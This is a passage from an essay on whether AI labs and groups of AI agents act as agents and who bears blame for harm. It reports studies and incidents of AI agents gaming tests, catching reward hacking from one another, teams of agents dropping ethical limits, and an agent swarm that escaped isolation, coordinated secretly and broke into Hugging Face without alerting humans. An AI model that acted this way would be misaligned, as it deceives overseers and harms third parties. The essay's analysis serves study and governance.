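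Other measures were more clearly expensive. Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees from teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected the company to do nothing for safety that would much interfere with its business plans. Anthropic's decision to move so many employees is some evidence that this expectation was too pessimistic.

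The two labs also slowed down for different reasons. OpenAI did so after its models had caused security incidents, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted his company's delay. We would not expect this difference if competition alone determined what labs do. It could reflect each lab's own priorities, or only the different views of Amodei and Altman. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Amodei announced the delay in a personal essay that began with his reasons for working on AI.

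In one case, a written rule might have driven the decision. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met a threshold in its safety policy because it expected AI to double the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic intends this threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model. The first commitment would therefore require a delay if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up and could not yet show that the risk was contained. Anthropic announced the delay 20 days later. But Amodei called the delay proactive, and the policy also allows delays that its commitments don't require, so the timing doesn't show that the rule led to the decision.

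The executives' wishes don't fully explain what labs do either. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, who have a lot of influence over how fast their own labs move. They had reason to ask for outside help if they believed that slowing down alone would mostly benefit their rivals. Amodei has also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. This suggests that what a lab will do alone differs a good deal from what its chief executive wants everyone to do.

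### Predictions that could fail

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can strengthen safety as well as weaken it, through a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become much more interested in those practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. However, if competition can lead to both stricter and looser rules, we can't use it to predict a lab's conduct unless we can say beforehand which to expect. For instance, we might expect a lab to copy safeguards that help it recruit and drop those that delay its products.

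The claim that a lab is an agent faces the same difficulty. Suppose Anthropic's goal is to make AI safer without losing its place among the leaders. This fits its decision to drop the promise to pause, its conditional commitments and its short delay, but we chose the goal after seeing all three. To be useful, the claim has to rule out some possible behavior. It implies, for example, that Anthropic would extend its delay if its main rivals also stopped and cut it short if one of them pulled far ahead, and that a new chief executive would make the same choices.

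Finding a goal for the whole AI ecosystem is even harder. If its goal were to develop AI as fast as possible, we would expect other labs and investors to make up for any lab that slowed down, but we would not expect the biggest labs to call for a slower pace. The goal "as fast as is safe" would fit those calls, but it would also fit almost any release or delay, much as a goal that values all outcomes equally would fit any behavior.

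Critch's account of competition doesn't need such a goal. If another lab always takes the place of one that slows down, then the pace of AI doesn't depend on which lab slows down, and a model that leaves out the labs' identities could be a valid abstraction of the industry without containing an agent. Anthropic's delay is a small test of this, since no accident of its own forced it to stop. If rivals train faster and the next big advance comes no later than it otherwise would, Critch's account gains support. If rivals also slow down without a law requiring it, each lab may instead prefer to be careful as long as the others are. Six weeks may be too short to tell, because the timing of a new model can easily vary by that much.

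## What experiments and incidents show about groups of AI agents

Researchers can run a team of AI agents thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with an AI lab. This lets them test whether a group acquires aims that its members lack when they work alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility emergent agency. It defines emergent behaviour as something a whole does that none of its interacting parts does when viewed individually, and distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals.

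Termites illustrate both emergent capabilities and emergent goals. One termite can't build a mound but a colony can, so the colony has an emergent capability. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but we may be able to predict the colony's behavior very well by ascribing that goal to it. Hammond and colleagues, like Dennett, ascribe goals only where doing so helps prediction. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they could push users' political views in one direction.

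The bots' effect on politics might be only a by-product, though. It would look more like a goal if the bots changed their methods whenever something pushed opinion back the other way. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. There are now several candidates, and each could have one or more of these explanations:

- Contagion: agents pick up a behaviour from one another, but each uses it for its own ends. An agent that sees only a record of what others did should then behave the same way, even if there is no group.
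- Shared agency: the agents pursue a common aim together, so they should divide the work and help one another.
- Group agency: the group has a goal of its own, which it should keep when members leave.

### Telling a team from a collection

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiments, ten copies of a model each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses after hearing "too low", the total may overshoot, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

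The test measures synergy, which is information about the future that the agents' guesses provide together but no single guess provides. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next result depends only on whether their guesses matched. An observer would need both guesses to predict the next result, because either one alone is no help. To rule out coincidence, Riedl also ran the test on data scrambled so that the guesses were mixed between agents or no longer lined up in time.

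Groups given plain instructions showed synergy but coordinated little towards the target. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents developed stable differences, but these complemented one another only when Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

But synergy doesn't require agency. When two switches on a staircase control one lamp, their positions together show whether it is on, though neither position does alone. Riedl also gave every agent the goal of hitting the target, so the groups didn't need a further goal. The test can distinguish a coordinated team from ten separate guessers, but it can't distinguish shared agency from group agency.

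### Teams that lose sight of a constraint

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running the same model. In each of the twelve tasks, business success conflicts with ethics. Ten tasks have an AI consultancy advise a client, in scenarios based on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged to be unlawful. In the other two, a software team builds either a news recommender whose most popular articles tend to be false, or a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a tight budget.

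The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's code. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single consultant a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. For the consultancy tasks, an AI grader scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

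In one case that Shen and colleagues describe in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising scrutiny from regulators.

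The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the whole proposal. Second, when some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had designed a balanced news algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

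Each agent may have left out the dissenters only to get on with its own task, so leaving them out doesn't necessarily mean the team was defending a goal. The aim of making money came from the client's request, and the team didn't need a new aim of its own to lose a constraint on it. Because the model stayed the same, the experiment can show that working as a team changed the outcome. To show group agency, researchers would have to replace members midway, or change only the manager's goal, and see what the team then pursued.

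With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, most of the difference disappeared in two of the three settings. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
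| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

If the team's structure had produced an aim of its own, we would expect the aim to persist better than this when the model changed. The structure also seems to matter little, since across 90 consultancies of different sizes and shapes, ethics scores depended mainly on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models and claim only that such gaps exist in some realistic settings.

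### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) directly tested whether reward hacking spreads among agents, in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. Agents could obey by handing in a proper solution and failing that test, or by pointing out the mistake in it.

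Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a single line in the teams' instructions, rather than to an aim that arises only in groups. The line told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and agents in teams who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

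Seeing a cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example was enough to change most agents' behaviour, as a later experiment with three OpenAI models showed:

| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheats | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
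| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In many of these experiments, the agent had no live teammates and instead read a file of earlier submissions that Vaid had supplied. In one comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat labelled as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt. An agent therefore hardly needs a group to pick up the behaviour. It may take the cheat's acceptance as permission, and it also learns a method that works. The method seems to matter even without acceptance, because 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had judged the cheat they saw, and the reviewer rejected the cheat in all but one of 172 cases.

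Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final rate down to 12%.

When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which is evidence against a lasting group aim to cheat. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the habit seems to have stayed mostly with the individual agent.

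These experiments distinguish contagion from cheating that would have happened anyway. They can't show much about shared agency, because the agents had no joint project and each submitted its own solution. Contagion isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single model, and all used the same kind of programming problem.

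Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody deliberately introduced it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical theorems. One found a way to make unproved statements pass the automatic check. The system added accepted proofs to a shared library, so other agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

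### The break-in at Hugging Face

The group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more organised. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

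Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Submitting the answers would have been enough to pass. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

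Agents probably joined the attack partly because others were doing it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in. But they weren't a random sample of OpenAI's agents. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

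The evidence for shared agency is stronger. The agents divided up the work, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and set up rules for putting actions on hold or vetoing them. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. A leading coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents that already expected the scorer to disqualify them had less to lose by doing this, but METR also found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

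Anderson suggests two ways to understand the agents' misconduct. Contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Some evidence supports the second reading. The founder of the main message board handed its notes to a successor with more time left, which continued the work, and members treated the board as an authority. But the board's procedures were unreliable. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Many members also wanted to fool the scorer, the board's main aim, before they found the board. Shared agency among the members explains most of what happened without a separate group agent.

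The agents kept forming groups, which fits Critch's account of robust agent-agnostic processes. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July without knowing it was there. Within two days, agents had created two more, and the founder of the main one didn't know about the other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model. Copies of a model that face the same obstacle may keep finding the same solution, even if no group survives to pass it on.

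Researchers could measure contagion by showing new copies of the model a frozen record of the board. They could test for group agency by removing the coordinators and checking whether the other agents kept pursuing the same aim. Something similar happened by accident on 12 July, when all the main coordinators of the attack stopped running and activity fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warned that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

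### From teams of models to AI labs

An AI lab is a better candidate for group agency than any of these groups because, unlike them, it has directors, a voting rule and people who can commit it to a contract. If a team of AI agents doesn't qualify as a group agent, that is weak evidence that a company doesn't.

The rates at which cheating spread don't apply to a lab's human staff either. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, whereas engineers have different backgrounds and may fear dismissal or prosecution. But people remember what their colleagues got away with, so bad habits could last longer in a lab than among Vaid's agents, which mostly didn't pass them on through notes.

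The findings apply most directly to labs whose models work mainly with one another. Suppose managers ask a team of agents to improve a model without weakening its safeguards, but the coordinating agent leaves that condition out of the tasks it assigns. An outsider who saw the result might conclude that the lab cared only about performance, even though its managers had asked for the safeguards to be preserved. Knowing how such a lab divides work among its models may be more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing what its executives want.

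The Hugging Face incident is also evidence about whether a lab and its models form one agent. OpenAI's agents pursued passing scores by means that its instructions ruled out. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only a handful in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. For those few days, the models' plans didn't serve the company's goals, and its managers lacked information they needed to correct the models. A company can still be an agent when some of its staff run a secret scheme, especially if it can discover the scheme and stop it. In this case, most of the agents had stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, locked out the rest.

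## Who is responsible when a lab or the whole industry causes harm

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. One could blame the company, the people who planned and ran the test, the models themselves, or the competition that pushes labs to work fast. Which of these makes sense depends partly on whether a group can deserve blame that its members don't.

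### What makes a group fit for blame

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit set three conditions for holding any agent responsible for what it does:

- It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong.
- It can judge its options morally, and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
- It has the control it needs to choose between the options.

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) adds that the agent must be able to act on its moral judgments as well as make them. The agent needs only "reasonable access" to the relevant information, so a company can still be blamed even if it didn't read its own safety reports.

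A lab could meet all three conditions. Its staff can study the dangers of a model, a committee can judge whether a test or release is acceptable, and managers can act on that judgment. List points to the ethics committees and compliance departments that many companies already have. These let outsiders raise moral objections with a company and get reasons in reply, which nobody can do with a dog or a hurricane. But a committee that executives routinely ignore would be weak evidence that the lab can act on moral judgments.

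A company has control only if it could have done something else and its own decision made the difference. A company whose board considers a safer plan and rejects it has this control. If one employee secretly sabotaged a test, the result would be more like a muscle spasm than something the company did.

### When individual blame falls short

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

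The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap more exactly, as a case where something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible, does what a human would have been responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. We could close the ferry gap by treating the company as responsible in its own right.

List warns against inferring that companies must be responsible just because responsibility gaps are undesirable. Some harms are nobody's fault, such as a stampede caused by an unusual and unforeseeable flow of pedestrians when neither they nor the police did anything wrong. Anyone who wants to blame a company therefore has to show that it meets the conditions for responsibility.

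A voting procedure can also produce a gap in responsibility. In List and Pettit's pay case, three employees vote on separate conditions and commit their company to a sacrifice that all of them oppose. Suppose three officials at a lab approve a dangerous test in the same way, and the model escapes. If people are responsible only for results they voted for, nobody is responsible for the escape. List makes the same point with a court of three judges.

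The officials don't seem entirely innocent, though, because each could have pointed out that all three opposed the test and asked for another vote. Blaming the group would at most cover whatever responsibility remained after we had blamed the officials for keeping quiet.

List likewise denies that blaming a group excuses its members. They can share responsibility for the roles they knowingly and willingly played, and people can be responsible for an AI system's actions in similar ways:

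| Role | In a company | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out | Managers, officials and representatives | Operators |
| Authorising | Directors, owners and regulators | Owners, providers and regulators |
| Designing | Founders and those who write its rules | Manufacturers and software designers |

At an AI lab, the same person may have roles in both columns. For example, a director may authorise both the lab's plans and the use of its models to carry them out.

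### Why closing a gap can spread the blame too thinly

Whether a lab can cause a harm for which no individual is responsible depends on what we require for responsibility. Suppose someone is responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it alone. If all five directors of a lab approve a dangerous test, and none could have stopped it by voting differently, then none is responsible by this standard.

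List mentions a looser requirement, under which a person is responsible if their contribution was a necessary part of some set of contributions that was enough to cause the result. Any three of the five votes would have been enough, and each vote in a set of three is necessary to that set, so all five directors are responsible under this requirement. But this can lead to diffusion, where so many people share responsibility that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

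The way a lab makes decisions matters too. Suppose two executives control whether a test goes ahead, and it causes harm. We can apply the stricter requirement to each arrangement:

| Whose approval the test needs | Who approved it | Who could have prevented it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both executives | Both | Both |
| Either executive | Both | Neither |
| Either executive | One | The one who approved it |
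| One named executive | That executive | That executive |

Requiring two signatures ensures that someone is responsible but makes the signers share the blame, while accepting either signature can leave nobody responsible. The computer scientists Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao proved in 2025 that two agents can avoid this diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone. In a larger group, the members have to choose one member to decide.

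This result is awkward for realists about group agency. If a lab let one executive decide on every dangerous test, it would be much easier to know whom to blame, but the lab's judgment would then be just that executive's, and the lab would lose the protection of a second opinion. A lab might reasonably require two signatures instead, and accept that blame will be harder to divide if something goes wrong.

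### Objections to blaming companies

Manuel Velasquez, who denies that companies literally have intentions, also denies that they are morally responsible for anything. In Velasquez's view, an agent is responsible for an act only if it formed the intention and carried it out with a body under its direct control. A company has no body of its own, so if it dumps waste in a river, the people who ordered the dumping and the people who opened the valves are responsible. Velasquez also worries that blaming the company lets these people escape blame while others bear the penalty.

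List compares a company to a person, whose actions depend on their muscles and brain but aren't the actions of those parts. Even if another agent took over the work of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, the actions would still belong to the whole person. That seems right, but we might also blame the replacement if it knew what the person was doing and could have refused to help. List can accept this, because a company's members can be responsible too. The dispute is about whether any blame is left for the company once each member has received their share. Velasquez could say that many of the ferry company's staff each deserved a little blame, and that the law failed because it looked for one person who deserved a lot.

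Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. In their view, even a robot that reasoned as well as a person would not be autonomous, because engineers had given it its values. One can say something similar about a company whose founders wrote its purpose.

But people don't choose their upbringing either. List observes that parents shape their children a great deal, yet aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison works better for companies than for AI models. A company can revise its own commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A lab can retrain a model, which parents can't do to an adult child who disagrees with them.

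Dylan Brown holds that a group's moral properties depend on those of its members. A company might then respond to moral reasons only because some of the people in it can. List allows for this possibility, but thinks it is enough that the company as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever means. The two views could lead to different conclusions if a lab gave its safety reviews to models that argued well about right and wrong without understanding either. List would ask whether good reasons still shaped the reviews and whether the reviews still guided the lab. On Brown's view, the lab might have lost part of what made it fit for blame.

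List argues that we can blame a company without giving it the rights of a person, though some critics fear that one requires the other. A company can have rights that serve people's interests, such as the right to own property, but it has none for its own sake because it almost certainly has no experiences. Courts can therefore fine a company or restrict what it does without weighing its suffering against anyone else's.

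### Whether the models share the blame

List regards companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, an AI system that met the same conditions could be responsible too. Vikram Bhargava and Velasquez argued in 2019 that the analogy with companies doesn't carry over to AI.

A company's judgments depend on those of its members, so any moral understanding it has may come from them. An AI model has no human members to supply such understanding, and its designers only influence what it does. List accepts that the theorems about voting don't apply to AI, but thinks the looser connection between a model and its designers makes it harder to reduce the model's responsibility to theirs. This matters only if the model can make moral judgments, and List didn't think existing systems could.

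The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have met the conditions only in part. They had alternatives, since they could have reported that their tasks were impossible. The agent that vetoed a manipulative email could apply a moral idea to a particular case, but its moral sense was rather patchy, since it objected to the email while taking part in a break-in. Blaming the agents would also achieve little, because they had no assets to pay compensation with and OpenAI deactivated the main model.

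Researchers in Oxford have proposed holding mixed groups of humans and AI systems responsible, which could help when neither the people nor the models fully explain a harm. This is harder to apply to OpenAI and its agents because the managers couldn't stop an attack they didn't know about. But OpenAI did have control earlier, when it decided which models to test and how closely to watch them. We similarly blame drunk drivers for crashes even if they could no longer steer, because they chose to drink and drive.

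If that decision was the main fault, the company can be responsible even if the models don't count as members of the group. The Oxford proposal would matter more if models had helped make the decision. Suppose a model reviewed the test environment and wrongly reported that it was secure, and busy managers accepted the report. The managers would share the blame for not checking, but the mistaken judgment would have come from the model.

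The law can also make someone pay without settling who deserves moral blame. Under strict liability, the owner or operator of an AI system pays for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable precaution. List suggests this for systems that can't be responsible themselves. A referee whose comments List quotes suggests vicarious liability instead, which makes employers answer for wrongs that employees commit while working for them. An AI system's owner would then be liable only if the system acted unreasonably while advancing the owner's purposes. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents met this condition, since they were trying to pass OpenAI's test by means that OpenAI had ruled out.

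Neither kind of liability helps if the damage is more than anyone can pay. Owners can buy insurance, as List expects, but insurers can cover only so much. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

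### Who answers for the industry

The AI development ecosystem doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility. Its labs, suppliers and governments each face moral choices, but no body chooses for all of them or judges what they should do together. If competition led to a disaster, there would be no agent to blame beyond these participants. This case wouldn't count as a responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition, which requires something that can act.

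That makes the ecosystem similar to the crowd in the stampede, but nobody could have foreseen the stampede, so it was nobody's fault. AI companies, by contrast, have often described the dangers of what they are building. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits collects many of their warnings. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Companies that foresee a danger can be to blame for their part in it, even if the industry as a whole can't be.

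The philosopher Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. Suppose strangers on a train watch one passenger attack another, and together they could easily restrain the attacker. Held argued that the strangers can be responsible for doing nothing if any reasonable person would see what to do. If it isn't clear what to do, they can still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

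Held also explained, in a passage that List quotes, why blame works differently for organised groups and random collections of people. An organised group consists of its members and a method for making decisions, so the group can be responsible for a failure without every member being responsible. A random collection consists only of its members, so if it is responsible, each of them is too.

AI labs aren't strangers to one another, as the passengers in Held's train example are, but like those passengers they have no common method for making decisions. If the labs ought to have agreed on safe ways of testing and failed to, Held's reasoning suggests that each lab shares the blame. An employee can sometimes blame the lab rather than themselves, but a lab can't blame the industry in the same way, because the industry isn't an organised body that can be held responsible.

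How much this duty requires depends on what a lab can achieve. Unlike Held's passengers, who lose little by cooperating, a lab that slows down may lose customers, and it can't make its rivals slow down too. It can still propose terms, promise to follow them if others do, and support laws that would bind everyone. The labs' public calls in September for a slower pace were a start, though an easy one. Governments arguably have a stronger duty because they can enforce an agreement.

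Courts have also found a way to make many companies pay for a harm without treating their industry as an agent. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, which Sindell blamed for her tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many years later Sindell couldn't identify the one that had supplied her mother.

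In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, had given her cancer, but she couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court ruled that she could sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. The court rejected the theories that the companies had acted in concert and that the industry as a whole was liable.

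Suppose AI agents of unknown origin caused $100 million of damage, and the victim sued three labs with 40%, 30% and 20% of the market. Under this rule, as the court later clarified it, the labs would pay $40 million, $30 million and $20 million, and the victim would bear the remaining $10 million.

The rule fits AI less well than it fitted DES. The companies all made DES to the same formula, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. A careful lab would pay as much as a careless one with the same sales. The rule is also meant for cases where one company's product caused the harm and we don't know which. It doesn't cover harm that resulted from the race between labs, such as when labs in general test their models less carefully.

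The non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. They are asking for a court order, so they don't need to divide any damages between the companies. They also cite incidents involving more than one lab, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia. If they won, none of the five labs would have to fear that another would carry on without it. But this wouldn't show that the industry had already been an agent, because the court would have imposed the common rule.

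### California's case against OpenAI

Everyone knows whose agents broke into Hugging Face, so market-share liability isn't needed in that case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against OpenAI's business, the foundation that controls it, and 100 "Does", placeholders for other defendants whom the state may identify later. It relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those that were unlawfully risky.

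California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, and that the test environment was flawed. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

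OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI is a moral agent, but the state's allegations match List and Pettit's conditions quite closely. If there were warning signs, OpenAI had reasonable access to the information it needed. If it broke its own policies, it had already judged what it ought to do. It also chose to run the test and could have run it differently. The monitoring it has since added suggests that it could have afforded a safer option, although the need for one was easier to see after the attack.

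Competition between labs may explain why OpenAI didn't take more care, but it would excuse the company only if it left OpenAI no reasonable alternative. Pusateri's reply could also count against the company, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

The main views assign the blame differently, and each would be harder to defend if certain facts came out:

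| View | Who is to blame for the break-in | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies are responsible agents (List) | OpenAI, and individuals for the roles they played | One executive made all the important decisions |
| Only people are responsible (Velasquez) | Those who planned, approved and ran the test | Their individual faults were too small to account for the harm |
| Unorganised groups can have a duty to organise (Held) | Each lab, for failing to help set common rules for safe testing | OpenAI could easily have tested safely without common rules |

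California describes OpenAI much as the inquiry described the ferry company, blaming "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A realist can treat this culture as a feature of the company, because it may survive when individuals leave. An eliminativist would look for the managers who rewarded speed and the staff who went along with them. Internal records could show who made which decisions, but the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has handed over little beyond public information and redacted messages.

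California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to want to blame both OpenAI and its people. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying "OpenAI is responsible" and rejecting the idea of passing "the blame to machines". He then said that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility. List could agree with all of this, but Velasquez could agree only that the people are responsible and that the blame shouldn't pass to machines. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has gone further by seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable in a separate case about ChatGPT.

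The remedies also affect different people. If OpenAI had to pay $100 million and the loss fell evenly on its shares, the foundation, which owns 26% of the company, would bear about $26 million. Some of the cost would then fall on the foundation's charitable work, whose beneficiaries had nothing to do with the test, and this is the kind of result that worries Velasquez.

An order to test models more safely would avoid much of that problem. It would also still bind OpenAI if Altman and the other executives left, whereas a penalty on any of them would not bind their successors. Someone who thinks only people deserve blame could support the order for that reason.

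## What each view implies for oversight

A regulator who wants to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face has to decide what the rules should target. If OpenAI is an agent, the rules should change how the company makes decisions. If competition steers every lab, the rules should change what competition rewards. If only people act, the rules should give duties to particular people and protect whistleblowers.

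### Regulating the company

Many AI rules apply to a model once its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws instead cover a developer based on some feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. A threshold for models goes out of date when developers learn to get more ability from less training. It can also miss harm from weak security or from models that a lab uses only internally.

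Regulators can adopt this approach without deciding whether companies are agents, since addressing rules to a company is also a convenient way to direct its managers. Realism adds a reason to inspect how a lab makes decisions. If the lab's habits outlast its staff, its current leaders' intentions only partly predict what it will do. An inspector of the three-person release committee would ask whether its findings bind the executives, who sets the order of the votes, and what happened the last time an executive disagreed. Entity-based rules could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model while spending too little for the law to cover it.

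Current laws mix the two approaches:

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
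| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of such models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

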